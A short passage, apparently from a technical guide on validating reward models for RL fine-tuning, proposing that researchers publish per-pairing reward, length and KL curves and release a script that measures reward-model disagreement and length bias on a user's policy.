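Researchers who run validation studies could publish the result for each pairing of reward model and policy, with the training settings and the full curves for reward, length and KL divergence. Users could then look up policies similar to their own instead of relying on one correlation. The researchers could also release a script that samples responses from a user's policy, scores them with several reward models, and reports the spread of the scores and their covariance with length. This would automate most of the fourth step, which requires the fewest resources of the steps that use the policy the team wants to train.
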